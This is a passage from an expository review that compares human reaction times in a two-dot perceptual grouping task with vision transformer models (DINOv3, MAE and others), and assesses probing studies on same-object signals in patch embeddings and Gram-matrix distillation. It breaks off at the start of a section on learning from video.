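*The Time Course of Perceptual Grouping in Natural Scenes* (Korjoukov, Jeurissen and colleagues, 2012) used an earlier version of the task, with 24 pictures of either two animals or two vehicles. Twenty people took 590 milliseconds on average to answer "same" when the dots were close together on the same part of one object. They took 29 milliseconds longer when the dots were twice as far apart, and 66 milliseconds longer when the far dot was also on a different part, such as a tiger's head instead of its body. Those last answers took 656 milliseconds on average, longer than the average "different" answer (644 milliseconds), so a general preference for "same" can't explain the whole pattern.

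Knowledge of objects also affects response times. When Korjoukov and colleagues turned the pictures upside down, people took 83 milliseconds longer to link dots on different parts of an object and 24 to 36 milliseconds longer for dots on the same part. Another group of participants, who only had to tell animals from vehicles, was equally fast with upright and inverted pictures. Turning a picture upside down doesn't change its smooth edges or matching colours, so the delay suggests that people use the familiar arrangement of an animal's parts to group them.

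Roelfsema and Houtkamp (2011), in *Incremental grouping of image elements in vision*, proposed an explanation for such delays. Some groupings form almost at once because individual neurons respond to particular combinations of features. Others form gradually as attention spreads through an object, so parts further from where it started take longer to be included.

In *Serial grouping of 2D-image regions with object-based attention in humans*, Jeurissen, Self and Roelfsema (2016) proposed a growth-cone model of how attention spreads through an object. Attention advances in steps, each covering the largest circle that fits inside the outline at that point, so it takes more steps to cross a narrow region than a broad one. They tested this by cueing one end of a bar and measuring when the same-object advantage peaked. It peaked after 344 milliseconds for broad bars, which needed about 3.3 steps,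 and after 463 milliseconds for narrow bars, which needed about 7.2. The additional 3.9 steps therefore took 119 milliseconds, or about 31 milliseconds per step. Two experiments with other shapes gave 22 and 24 milliseconds per step.

The growth-cone model explained 72 percent of the variation in reaction times for dots on plain wedges, and 41 percent for outline drawings of animals and vehicles. For colour pictures, it was no better than simpler models, including one that used only the straight-line distance between the dots. Jeurissen and colleagues had calculated the model's steps from outlines alone, so it did not use colour, texture or anything people know about animals.

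A vision transformer's embeddings might supply this missing information. *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that spreads attention through these embeddings. It starts at the patch under the central dot and adds connected patches whose embedding similarity is above a threshold. It then averages the similarities over the whole segment, lowers the threshold and repeats. The predicted reaction time is the number of steps the segment takes to reach the second dot, or 21 if it hasn't reached the dot after 20 steps.

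Adeli and colleagues tried out threshold settings but did not otherwise fit this algorithm to the task or to object labels. With embeddings from DINOv2, a successor to DINO, its predictions correlated with people's reaction times at 0.25. With an older convolutional network, which processes images with small sliding filters, the correlation was about 0.1. The algorithm correctly predicted that people would answer more slowly when two dots on one object were farther apart, but it wrongly predicted the same for dots on different objects. The human data appear to be the same as in the 2026 study, since the numbers of participants and images match, so what is new in the later study is how it tests the models.

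### Decoding same or different

In the 2026 study, Adeli and colleagues replaced the spreading algorithm with trained readouts, which are small neural networks. For each trial, the readout's input is the model's last-layer embeddings of the two patches under the dots. For a vision transformer, each embedding has 768 numbers, so the input has 1,536.

They trained one readout to answer "same" or "different" on about 30,000 pairs of dots, which the same algorithm had placed on other COCO photographs. They then tested it on the 1,020 trials from the experiment. Guessing would get 50 percent right. The readout got 91.9 percent right with DINOv3, the latest model in the DINO family. It got 70.6 or 72.2 percent, depending on the training data, with transformers of the same size that had learned to label images. It got 80.7 percent with MAE, which learns by filling in hidden patches.

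The DINOv3 readout matches COCO's masks on 91.9 percent of trials, slightly more than the average participant's 90 percent. These scores don't show how often the readout and the participant agree with each other. They would agree on only 81.9 percent of trials if they never made the same mistake, and on 98.1 percent if the readout erred only where the participant did.

### Predicting which pairs are slow

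The reaction times provide a more direct comparison with people. Adeli and colleagues trained a second readout to predict each trial's average reaction time from the same two embeddings. They divided the 1,020 trials into ten parts and predicted each part with a readout trained on the other nine. They repeated this from ten random starting points and averaged the predictions.

The researchers scored the predictions with the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders. It is 1 if the model ranks the trials from fastest to slowest in the same order as people do, even if its predicted times are all off by a constant amount.

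Adeli and colleagues estimated the noise ceiling by correlating the average times of two halves of the participants over 20 random splits. They then correlated the model's predictions with the halves' times and divided the result by the average correlation between halves.

Suppose, for example, that the two halves correlate at 0.50 and the model correlates with each half at 0.40. The normalised score is then 0.40/0.50, or 0.80. A score of 1 would mean that the model predicts one half of the participants as well as the other half does. A model could score above 1, because the other half's average is itself noisy. The square-root calculation used earlier for graded ratings gives a perfect model a correlation of √0.50, or 0.71, with either half, and so a normalised score of 1.41.

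In the real data, the halves correlated at 0.42. The table gives the results for all nine models. ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. ImageNet-1K and the larger ImageNet-21K are collections of labelled photographs.

| Model | Training | Same or different, % correct | Correlation with reaction times | Divided by 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 transformer | self-supervised | 91.9 | 0.348 | 0.83 |
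| DINOv2 transformer | self-supervised | 89.0 | 0.324 | 0.77 |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt | copied from a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7 | 0.321 | 0.76 |
| MAE transformer | self-supervised | 80.7 | 0.313 | 0.74 |
| DINO transformer | self-supervised | 76.5 | 0.298 | 0.71 |
| ImageNet-21K transformer | supervised | 72.2 | 0.247 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet-1K transformer | supervised | 70.6 | 0.249 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet-21K ConvNeXt | supervised | 67.4 | 0.235 | 0.56 |
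| ImageNet-1K ConvNeXt | supervised | 60.0 | 0.197 | 0.47 |

Adeli and colleagues acknowledge a gap between DINOv3's score of 0.83 and the ceiling, which they put at 1. By the argument above, the gap is larger, because a perfect model would correlate with each half at about √0.42, or 0.65, and DINOv3 reached 0.348, which is 54 percent of that. The ranking of the models stays the same, because every score is divided by the same number.

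DINOv3's predictions correlated with the average times of all participants even within each of the four conditions, so they reflected more than the differences between conditions. The correlations ranged from 0.32 (different objects, far) to 0.43 (same object, close). For the weakest model, the supervised ConvNeXt with the smaller training set, they ranged from 0.20 to 0.33.

The weakest model's embeddings barely support the same-or-different judgement, at 60 percent against a chance level of 50, yet its normalised score for reaction times is more than half of DINOv3's. Much of what makes a trial predictably slow may therefore have little to do with which patches belong together. A dot might be hard to see against its background, for example, or lie in a cluttered part of the image. The readout can also learn something from the second dot's position, since transformer embeddings carry information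 about position. A useful baseline would be a readout given only the dots' coordinates and the colours around them.

Adeli and colleagues repeated the reaction-time test with a linear readout to check whether the results depended on the readout's complexity. The models came out in the same order, which makes overfitting less of a concern. But a linear readout of two joined embeddings computes a score from the embedding of each dot's patch and adds the two scores, so it can't compare the embeddings with each other. The ranking therefore doesn't depend on comparing the patches. The second patch's embedding could still show on its own that the patch lies on the central object, since earlier layers have mixed in information from the rest of the image.

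The division into ten parts is another possible weakness. Each photograph appears in four trials with the same central dot, and Adeli and colleagues describe dividing up trials, not photographs. If a photograph's four trials ended up in different parts, the readout could learn from some of them that people are generally slow on that photograph and apply this to a held-out one. All nine models would have had this advantage, but those whose embeddings best distinguish photographs might have gained more.

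### What the ranking shows about training

Adeli and colleagues conclude that the training objective matters more than the architecture. DINOv3's large lead over the supervised transformers is not the best evidence for this, because the models differ in data and scale as well as objective. *UltraBench 2* (2026) describes the smaller DINOv3 models as distilled from a 7-billion-parameter model, meaning that they learned to reproduce its outputs. That larger model was trained on 1.689 billion images.

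MAE and the supervised ImageNet-1K transformer make a fairer comparison, because they have the same architecture and Adeli and colleagues list neither as having trained on a large dataset. MAE is 10 points better at the same-or-different judgement and scores 0.74 against 0.59 on reaction times. More labelled data doesn't close the gap, since the ImageNet-21K transformer does about as well as the ImageNet-1K one. So the training objective probably matters, although the two models may also differ in many other details of their training.

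The claim that DINO's objective works best is harder to accept. Adeli and colleagues write that MAE falls between the DINO models and the supervised ones, but in their figures it beats the original DINO on both tests. MAE's similarity maps also ranked above the original DINO's in the 2023 study. This may be because some objectives train the patch embeddings directly. The original DINO matches summaries of whole crops, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 add an objective for individual patches, and MAE reconstructs individual patches. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (Li, Salehi and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion about MAE using a different probe, so MAE's rank remains uncertain.

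### An object score from patch similarities

A trained readout may extract information that is spread across the embeddings in a complicated way. Adeli and colleagues therefore also measured whether the patches most similar to a given patch lie on the same object. This simpler test requires no training, though it does need COCO's masks to locate the object.

For each trial, they calculated the cosine similarity between the embedding at the central dot and every other patch embedding. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. This produced a map of how closely each patch resembles the central one.

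Here is an invented map for a very coarse image of the table, with the reference patch on the body of the first mug.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 (first mug) | 0.80 (first mug) | 0.30 (table) |
| 0.40 (its handle) | reference patch | 0.60 (second mug) |
| 0.20 (table) | 0.15 (table) | 0.10 (table) |

Apart from the reference patch, three patches belong to the first mug and five don't. A threshold turns the map into a segment made up of the patches above the threshold. The *true positive rate* is the share of the three mug patches that are in the segment, and the *false positive rate* is the share of the other five that are in it.

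| Threshold | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 2/3 | 1/5 |
| 0.35 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold gives a *ROC curve*. The area under it is 1 if every patch on the object is more similar to the reference than every patch off it, and about 0.5 if similarity is unrelated to the object. In the example, the true positive rate is 2/3 until the false positive rate reaches 0.2, and 1 after that. The area is 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.8 × 1, or about 0.93. Equivalently, in 14 of the 15 pairs of a patch on the mug and a patch off it, the patch on the mug is more similar to the reference. In the remaining pair, the patch on the second mug is more similar to the reference than the handle is. A model that grouped patches by category would make more mistakes of this kind.

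Adeli and colleagues averaged the two rates over all trials and calculated the area for each model. The DINO family scored highest, led by DINOv3. In DINOv3, the score rose in deeper layers and was similar across the parallel attention operations of the last layer, so no single operation was responsible for it. Larger models aren't necessarily better on this measure. In the 2023 study, which used maps from the second dot, the smallest of three DINOv2 models scored 0.88 at best and the largest scored 0.84. The largest model also predicted reaction times less well.

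Across the nine models, the object score and the reaction-time score were strongly correlated (rank correlation 0.917 with the linear readout for reaction times). Models whose patch similarities follow objects more closely also have embeddings that better predict people's reaction times. Because this correlation is between models, it is compatible with the modest accuracy that even the best model achieves on individual trials.

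The sample of nine models is also small, and the models aren't independent. Four belong to the DINO family or learned from one of its members. On reaction times, the four supervised models score 0.59 or less, and the other five score 0.71 or more. A variable recording only whether a model's training was supervised would have a rank correlation of 0.87 with the scores in the table. Any property that separates these two groups could therefore produce a correlation almost as high as the one for the object score. Testing whether patch similarity itself matters requires changing it while leaving as much of the model as possible unchanged.

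### Copying a Gram matrix

The Gram matrix makes such a change possible. For an image with 196 patches, it has 196 × 196 = 38,416 entries. With **x**ᵢ for the embedding of patch *i*, each entry is the cosine similarity

*G*ᵢⱼ = **x**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ / (|**x**ᵢ| |**x**ⱼ|).

Each row of the Gram matrix is the similarity map of one patch. The matrix records which patches resemble each other, but not what the individual numbers in the embeddings stand for. Rotating all the embeddings in the same way doesn't change it, so two models can have the same Gram matrix and quite different embeddings.

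Adeli and colleagues took the four supervised models and retrained only the last block of each. The models had to keep classifying ImageNet photographs while they also learned to match the Gram matrix of the DINOv3 transformer. The quantity to minimise was

*L* = *L*_class + 10 × mean of (*G*ᵢⱼ(student) − *G*ᵢⱼ(DINOv3))²,

where *L*_class is the usual classification error and the mean runs over all pairs of patches. If the supervised model gave a mug's handle and body a similarity of 0.3 and DINOv3 gave them 0.7, for example, this pair would have a squared error of 0.16. The weight of 10 brings the two terms to a similar size.

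Same-or-different accuracy rose in all four models, by roughly 8 to 18 percentage points. Their reaction-time scores rose too, more for the transformers than for the ConvNeXts. The ImageNet-21K transformer went from 0.59 to 0.72 and the ImageNet-1K transformer from 0.59 to 0.70, each closing about half the gap to DINOv3's 0.83. The models classified ImageNet photographs as accurately as versions retrained the same way without the Gram term, so the gains don't come from better recognition.

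The object score also rose, but it is calculated from rows of the Gram matrix, so a model that copies the matrix of a high-scoring teacher will score higher almost automatically. The results from the two readouts are more informative because the retraining used neither COCO's masks nor human reaction times.

To check whether learning anything from a better model would produce the same gains, Adeli and colleagues ran a control on the two supervised transformers. They trained these models to match DINOv3's CLS token, an extra embedding that summarises the whole image, instead of its Gram matrix. One model's reaction-time score stayed at 0.59 and the other's fell from 0.59 to 0.58. Adeli and colleagues take this as evidence that the gains came from learning the relations between patches.

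The control rules out the possibility that just any information from DINOv3 would have helped, but it was a weak competitor to the Gram term. Rawlekar, Swain and colleagues, in *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers*, argue that the CLS token dilutes the object information in the relations between patches because it is trained to summarise the entire image. In a standard vision transformer, matching the last layer's CLS token also does not directly train that layer's patch embeddings, which the readouts use. Those embeddings change only because the patches share the block's weights with the CLS token, whereas the Gram term acts on every patch.

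The experiment therefore supports a limited causal claim, that changing the patch similarities in the last block of a supervised transformer by copying them from DINOv3 makes human reaction times easier to predict from its embeddings. It is less clear which similarities are responsible. DINOv3's Gram matrix reflects objects, but presumably also categories, textures and positions, and the supervised models had to copy all of it. One could separate these by building a target matrix from object masks, with high similarity between patches on the same object and low similarity between all others. If that worked as well as DINOv3's matrix, object structure would be a good explanation for the improvement. Another useful comparison would be the Gram matrix of a teacher with a low object score.

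Adeli and colleagues see further support in how DINOv3 was made. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) found that patch embeddings got worse during long training as the whole-image objective came to dominate. They introduced *Gram anchoring*, which pushes the model's Gram matrix towards that of an earlier version of the model with better patch embeddings. This improved results on tasks that need an output for every part of an image. It shows that preserving patch similarities helps on computer-vision benchmarks, but the model was not compared with people. DINOv2 had no Gram anchoring and still reached 89.0 percent on the same-or-different judgement and 0.77 on reaction times, so most of the family's advantage over supervised models must come from something else.

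The effect of Gram anchoring also varies between models. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) reports experiments with a target matrix from a DINO model. In a mid-sized transformer, anchoring made it substantially easier to match corresponding places in two views of an image. In a larger transformer, it didn't consistently help with this, but it made properties such as colour easier to recover from the deep layers. Adeli and colleagues retrained supervised models of only one size and used the same teacher for all of them, so their gains may not carry over to other combinations of model size and teacher.

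## Probing models for same-object information

The readouts in the two-dot study tested how well a model's embeddings predict human judgements. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, by Li, Salehi and colleagues, instead examines whether embeddings contain information about objects at all, and in what form. The study had no human participants. The researchers trained simple probes to predict from two patch embeddings whether both patches lie on the same object. They call this information IsSameObject, and a plainer name is the *same-object signal*.

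### Why look at pairs of patches

A patch is the smallest unit that a vision transformer represents, and a mug usually covers many patches. If the network groups them, the grouping must lie in relations between patches. Patches exchange information only through attention, which compares them by taking the dot product of a query and a key. Queries and keys are linear functions of the patches' embeddings, so the dot product is a weighted sum of products of one number from each embedding. Li and colleagues reasoned that if a network uses information about which patches belong to the same object to direct attention, a probe of the same mathematical form should be able to recover that information.

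They ran ADE20K photographs through a frozen DINOv2-Large, which divided each one into 1,369 patches. They trained several probes at every layer on pairs drawn from 64 random patches per image. Below, **x** and **y** are the embeddings of the two patches in a pair, and σ turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1.

- Linear: σ(**w** · **x** + **w** · **y** + *b*)
- Diagonal quadratic: σ(Σₖ *w*ₖ *x*ₖ *y*ₖ + *b*)
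- Full quadratic: σ(Σₖ Σₗ *x*ₖ *W*ₖₗ *y*ₗ + *b*), where *W* is symmetric
- Pointwise: **p** · **q**, where **p** = softmax(*C***x** + **c**) and **q** = softmax(*C***y** + **c**)

The linear probe, like the linear readout in the two-dot study, only adds up a score for each patch. Suppose one number in the embedding is +1 for patches on the left mug and −1 for patches on the right mug. Two patches on the left mug add up to 2, two on the right to −2, and one on each to 0. The correct answer is "same" for 2 and −2 but "different" for 0, so no single threshold on the sum works. Multiplying the two numbers instead gives 1, 1 and −1, which a single threshold can separate.

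From the middle layers onward, the full quadratic probe did better than all the others. Its advantage over the linear probe means that the signal isn't just a property of each patch alone, such as lying on something large. The diagonal probe multiplies each dimension only by its counterpart, so its lower score suggests that the signal is spread over combinations of dimensions rather than held in a few dedicated ones.

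The pointwise probe first assigns each patch to a category or to a numbered object, then checks whether the assignments match. The category version would label patches from two different mugs "cup" and so count them as the same object. The quadratic probe did better than this version, so the embeddings must contain something that distinguishes patches beyond their category. The numbered-object version also did worse than the quadratic probe, but its task was harder because the numbering is arbitrary and changes from image to image.

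One can factor a pairwise probe's *W* so that the probe first turns each patch's embedding into a shorter vector and then compares the two shorter vectors. Li and colleagues call these binding vectors, after *binding*, the psychologists' word for joining an object's features into a whole. A patch's binding vector is the same whichever patch it is compared with, so the probe can succeed even if the network stores no facts about pairs.

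### Results across models

Most pairs of patches in ADE20K lie on different objects, so a probe that labels every pair "different" is right 72.6 percent of the time. The table compares the large version of each model with that baseline. The fourth column gives the share of the baseline's errors that the probe eliminates, and the last column gives the best layer's position, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

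| Model | % correct | Points above baseline | Baseline errors eliminated | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 90.2 | 17.6 | 64% | 0.78 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | 84.2 | 11.6 | 42% | 0.39 |
| CLIP | 82.9 | 10.3 | 38% | 0.65 |
| MAE | 76.3 | 3.7 | 14% | 0.13 |

The other DINOv2 models scored between 86.7 and 88.8 percent, and the biggest of them did slightly worse than DINOv2-Large.

Because so many of the pairs are "different", a probe can reach 90.2 percent accuracy while getting many "same" pairs wrong. For instance, a probe that got 97 percent of the "different" pairs right would need to get only 72 percent of the "same" pairs right to reach that accuracy.

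Li and colleagues also tried a single threshold on the distance between two patch embeddings, which got 77.16 percent, slightly more than the trained probe got from MAE. Their other simple baselines, such as cosine similarity, are harder to interpret because the formulas, as printed, give *less* similar patches a higher probability of lying on one object. This may be a misprint, but if the experiments used those formulas, the quadratic probe was compared with weak baselines.

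### Does the model use the signal?

Li and colleagues first compared the same-object scores at one layer with the attention weights at the next. In the middle layers the correlation was positive but small, 0.16 in one layer and 0.20 in another. They consider a small correlation reasonable because attention has many other functions.

They also altered the binding vectors in layer 18 of DINOv2-Large, where the signal was strongest. They either shuffled the vectors among an image's patches or used the true object masks to move each patch's vector towards the average for its object. They then retrained simple segmentation heads on the altered embeddings and measured the mean IoU of the predicted masks. When they shuffled the vectors, they also calculated the DINO training loss (lower is better).

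| Binding vectors | Category masks, mean IoU (%) | Instance masks, mean IoU (%) | DINO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 44.14 | 35.14 | 0.6182 |
| Half shuffled | 41.03 | 31.39 | 0.6591 |
| All shuffled | 39.20 | 28.19 | 0.6749 |
| Halfway to object average | 44.91 | 36.37 | not measured |
| Replaced by object average | 43.59 | 37.02 | not measured |

Shuffling hurt the instance masks more than the category masks (a relative loss of 20 percent against 11), as expected if the vectors help distinguish individual objects. But shuffling any sizeable part of an embedding could make the masks worse. A good control would be to shuffle a random component of the same size. The improvement from averaging is also less impressive than it looks, because the averages were computed from the correct masks, which gave the segmentation head part of the answer.

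Li and colleagues acknowledge that they don't establish a causal relationship between object binding and performance on other tasks. They also acknowledge that their analysis assumes the probe splits each embedding cleanly into a "feature" part and a "binding" part. If the binding part also contains position or texture, shuffling it removes those too.

### A signal that weakens with distance

Position is a particular concern because nearby patches usually lie on the same object, so a probe can score well by treating nearness as evidence. *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (Singal, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher, examines how the same-object signal depends on the distance between patches. Singal trained the full quadratic probe, the diagonal one and a small neural network on equal numbers of "same" and "different" pairs. He then measured how likely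 each probe was to classify same-object pairs correctly.

The probability fell with distance and levelled off. Singal describes it with the formula

*P*(*d*) = *a* · exp(−*d*/λ) + *c*,

where *d* is the distance in patches, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and *c* is the floor that it approaches. For DINOv3 on COCO photographs, λ was about 5.5 and *c* about 0.43. Taking *a* = 0.35 purely for illustration, two patches of one object that are 2 patches apart have a probability of 0.35 × exp(−2/5.5) + 0.43, or 0.67. At 5.5 patches it is 0.56, at 11 patches 0.48, and at 16.5 patches 0.45. Singal measured 0.69 for the nearest pairs and 0.44 for pairs more than 15 patches apart.

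On ADE20K, the probe's accuracy on "same" pairs fell from 97.5 percent for objects that cover 2 to 4 patches to 61.6 percent for objects that cover at least 64. The drop seems to be mainly due to distance, since only large objects contain distant pairs. When Singal compared pairs 3 to 6 patches apart in DINOv3, the average probability was 0.66 or 0.67 whatever the object's size.

People in the two-dot task were also slower when two dots on one object were farther apart, but they were almost as accurate. The probe's errors at long range therefore don't match the way distance affected people.

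All three probes show the decay, which Singal takes as evidence that it comes from the model's representation and not from the probe. But the size of the drop varied a lot. In DINOv3, the probability fell by 0.19 between near and far pairs with the quadratic probe and by 0.44 with the neural network. All three probes also learned from the same kind of training pairs, which Singal describes as balanced between "same" and "different" but not matched for distance. If the nearby training pairs were mostly "same", relying on proximity could have improved each probe's accuracy in training. Training the probes on distance-matched pairs would show how much of the decay remains.

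Singal concedes that some decay is close to expected, because neighbouring patches have similar features, and gives more weight to the floor. But a probe with no information, trained on balanced pairs, would give every pair a probability of 0.5, so a floor of 0.43 doesn't by itself show that distant patches remain linked. The floor reflects information about the object if the probe links patches of different objects less often at the same distance, say 10 percent of the time, but not if it also links them 43 percent of the time.

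Singal's controls for object size are more convincing. Partly hidden objects at first seemed to have a stronger signal than fully visible ones, by about 8 to 10 points, but they also tended to be larger and more central. When Singal compared objects of similar size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 in DINOv2, so occlusion itself seems to matter little.

### Two identical mugs

The two mugs on the kitchen table share a category and an appearance, so they are a hard test of whether a model tells individual objects apart. Singal found that a probe correctly labeled patches on two different objects as "different" 12 to 13 percentage points less often when the objects belonged to the same category. The gap remained after matching pairs for distance (12.6 points) or for object size (13.1 points). Some of the gap comes from resemblance, but a classifier based only on cosine similarity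 had a gap about half as large or less, at 4.8 points in DINOv2 and 6.0 in DINOv3.

On COCO, the gap was 10.5 points overall and 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches. Mugs in a photograph of a table would often be that small. A probe would therefore be noticeably more likely to merge the two mugs than a mug and the saucer, though the gap doesn't show how often it would do either.

Li and colleagues used an image similar to the mug scene, with two identical red cars, a third red car of another make and a red boat. In the early layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe grouped patches with similar surfaces. In the middle layers it distinguished the individual cars, but in the late layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. Li and colleagues also prove that attention gives two identical patches identical outputs if the patches have no position information. The model therefore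 needs position information to tell identical cars apart, and a patch's position did become harder to decode in the late layers, where the probe grouped the cars together.

One artificial image is weak evidence, and Singal's results on photographs don't show the same trend. In DINOv2, the same-category gap was largest halfway through the network, at 13.5 points, and fell to 4.0 points at the end. Both results could be right, since photographs rarely contain exact duplicates and a small gap can also occur when a model separates all objects poorly. Singal also sampled only four layers and calls this part of the work exploratory.

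Sabri, Bilodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Objects as Addresses*, designed a test in which neither category nor proximity helps to tell whether two patches lie on the same object. Both patches in every pair lie on objects of the same category. For each distance and direction between patches, the test has as many pairs on one object as on two. Proximity alone separated same-object from different-object pairs with an area under the ROC curve of 0.79 on COCO before this matching and 0.5 (chance) after it. With matched pairs, the cosine similarity of patch embeddings reached only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight models. In an image of two mugs, a patch on one mug is then only slightly more similar to another patch on that mug than to an equally distant patch on the other mug.

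The individual mugs are easier to tell apart inside the network's attention heads. Sabri and colleagues chose the best head in each model using labelled images, then tested it on other images. Comparisons based on queries, keys or attention weights scored 0.62 to 0.81, depending on the model. Comparisons of values, the vectors that attention averages, were worse at separating individuals but better at identifying categories.

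They also calculated an *attention address* for each patch, the average position of the patches it attends to, weighted by attention. In DINOv2, different body parts of one person tended to have nearby addresses, while the same parts on different people had separate ones (an area of 0.935, against 0.651 for embedding similarity). Pixel-identical copies of a zebra also got separate addresses. When the researchers moved one copy, its address moved by 4.68 patches on average and the other copy's address moved by 0.98. This was in layer 10 of 12, so a late layer can keep identical objects apart in its attention even if a probe of late embeddings merges them, as with the red cars.

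In a further experiment, Sabri and colleagues changed a patch's query in this head so that it specified the same region as the query of a patch on another person. The patch's attention switched from the first person to the second. This is better causal evidence than a correlation between probe scores and attention. However, attention in the later heads they checked still favoured the original person, so the edit redirected one head without changing which person the network as a whole associated with the patch.

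For the mugs, direct similarity between patch embeddings mostly reflects category and neighbourhood. The networks contain some information about which mug is which, but it is concentrated in particular heads and depends on location. That dependence is not necessarily a flaw, since people also use location to tell identical things apart. It would be a flaw if the model lost track of which mug was which as soon as they moved, but still images can't test that.

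### Conflicting results for MAE

The studies disagree most about MAE. Li and colleagues found it close to the baseline at every layer and concluded that a strong same-object signal depends on the training objective. Singal obtained an area under the curve of 0.54 for MAE, barely above chance, and 0.85 for CLIP. But MAE did better than the supervised transformers in the two-dot study by Adeli and colleagues, and it was among the best models in the matched test by Sabri and colleagues.

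Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) also report a favourable result in *I Walk the Line*. They trained the same kind of quadratic probe as Li and colleagues, on artificial images that each contained two identical coloured blobs. MAE scored 99.0 percent, the highest of seven models. When they scrambled the blobs' patches, the probe was still right up to 87.3 percent of the time, so much of its success came from cues such as proximity.

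The scores below use different measures and can be compared only within a row.

| Study | MAE size | Pairs | Readout | MAE | Comparison model | Chance or baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | large | ADE20K, mostly "different" | quadratic, best layer | 76.3% | supervised, 84.2% | 72.6% |
| Singal | large | COCO, balanced | one probe, one layer | 0.54 | CLIP, 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Adeli and colleagues | base | COCO, matched for distance | neural network, last layer | 80.7% | supervised, 70.6% | 50% |
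| Sabri and colleagues | base | Pascal VOC, one category, matched offsets | attention in one head | 0.81 | supervised, 0.65 | 0.5 |
| Tartaglini and Lepori | base | identical blobs | quadratic, best layer | 99.0% | supervised, 95.5% | 50.1% |

The conflict is larger than the accuracies alone make it look, because the baselines differ. MAE eliminates only 14 percent of the baseline's errors where its accuracy is 76.3 percent, but 61 percent where its accuracy is 80.7 percent. The different baselines also can't explain why MAE ranks below a supervised model in one study and above it in three others.

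The choice of layer probably isn't the main reason either. Li and colleagues tried every layer, including the last, which gave Adeli and colleagues their good result. Singal tested only one layer, so an unlucky choice could have contributed to Singal's result.

Pair sampling is a more plausible explanation. ADE20K labels walls and floors as well as cups, and a random pair can combine very different parts of one large region. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) reports that MAE groups patches by texture and colour, which would work well for a uniformly coloured blob and badly for an object whose parts look different. But Singal's pairs came from COCO, like those in the two-dot study, and were balanced between "same" and "different", so neither ADE20K's labels nor the excess of "different" pairs can explain Singal's result.

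The readouts differ too. *Analyzing Local Representations of Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2024) reports that a few dimensions of MAE's patch embeddings vary far more than the rest. Classifying patches by their nearest neighbours works poorly with these embeddings, while a linear probe does reasonably well. A quadratic probe multiplies dimensions together, so the few high-variance ones might dominate its training. The network in the two-dot study doesn't start from such products, and it can also use clues from a single patch. Still, Tartaglini and Lepori got 99.0 percent from MAE with a quadratic probe, so using a quadratic probe isn't enough to hide the signal, at least in simple images.

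Another possibility is that MAE separates objects mainly in its attention. Sabri and colleagues clustered the patches of COCO photographs and compared the clusters with the annotated objects, using a score that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. Clustering MAE's final embeddings scored 0.177. Clustering patches by the region each patch's query attends to scored 0.617, slightly more than the same method achieved with DINOv2. This would explain why a simple comparison of embeddings fails to separate the objects, but not why the two-dot readout found so much same-object information in the last layer.

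The results also split by model size, with both poor ones coming from the large MAE and all three good ones from the base version. None of the studies tested both sizes. The way researchers ran the model could also explain the poor results. During training, MAE shuffles the patches to hide most of them, and if this stayed on during a test, the probe would receive embeddings with the wrong labels. Neither paper with a poor result gives any sign that this happened, but it would be easy to check.

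The cause therefore remains unknown. An informative experiment would apply the quadratic probe and the two-dot readout to both sizes of MAE, using the same pairs. Until then, MAE is weak evidence that a same-object signal emerges only under certain training objectives.

### What probes can't settle

A poor score doesn't prove that the information is missing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, make this precise. If *O* stands for the facts about objects and *Z* for the representation, then the information that *Z* contains about *O* is

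*I*(*O*; *Z*) = *H*(*O*) − *H*(*O* | *Z*),

where *H*(*O*) is the initial uncertainty about the objects and *H*(*O* | *Z*) is what remains for an ideal decoder. A real probe's average loss on new data can't be lower than *H*(*O* | *Z*), so subtracting the loss from *H*(*O*) gives only a minimum. For balanced "same" and "different" pairs, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.9 bits shows that the embeddings contain at least 0.1 bits about the answer, and a better probe might find more.

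Huang and colleagues also distinguish grouping patches from binding features. If one mug is white with a blue handle and another is blue with a white handle, a model has to match each colour to the right part of the right mug to describe them correctly. A same-object probe doesn't test this. In their experiments, the CLS token held less than half of this binding information, while the full set of patch embeddings held nearly all of it.

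The labels also limit what the probes can show about human perception. The probes' correct answers come from dataset annotations, so a score of 90.2 percent measures agreement with ADE20K's conventions. Singal used ADE20K's part labels to check pairs such as a patch on a handle and a patch on its mug. The probe grouped such pairs as often as it grouped two patches elsewhere on the mug. But Singal had trained the probe to do this, using masks of whole objects in which a handle belongs to its mug.

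Someone could train a second probe on part masks, with "different" as the correct answer for the mug's handle and body. Both probes might succeed on the same frozen embeddings. The embeddings would then support treating the mug either as one object or as separate parts, and neither probe's accuracy would indicate which division the model relies on or which a person looking at the table would choose.

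## Segments defined by what moves together

A simple physical test of whether a mug and its handle are one object or two is to push the mug and see whether the handle moves with it. A group based mainly at Stanford University has built segmenters and a benchmark for Spelke objects, the units this test identifies.

*Unsupervised Segmentation in Real-World Images via Spelke Object Inference* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2022) formally defines two pieces of matter as belonging to the same object if, whatever action sets one of them in sustained motion, the other barely moves relative to it. A mug and its handle meet this condition, but a mug and the saucer under it don't, because lifting the mug leaves the saucer behind. The definition also depends on who or what is acting, and Chen and colleagues mention human hands and a robotic gripper. A plumber with tools can move a kitchen sink that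 someone clearing the table can't.

### Learning from video

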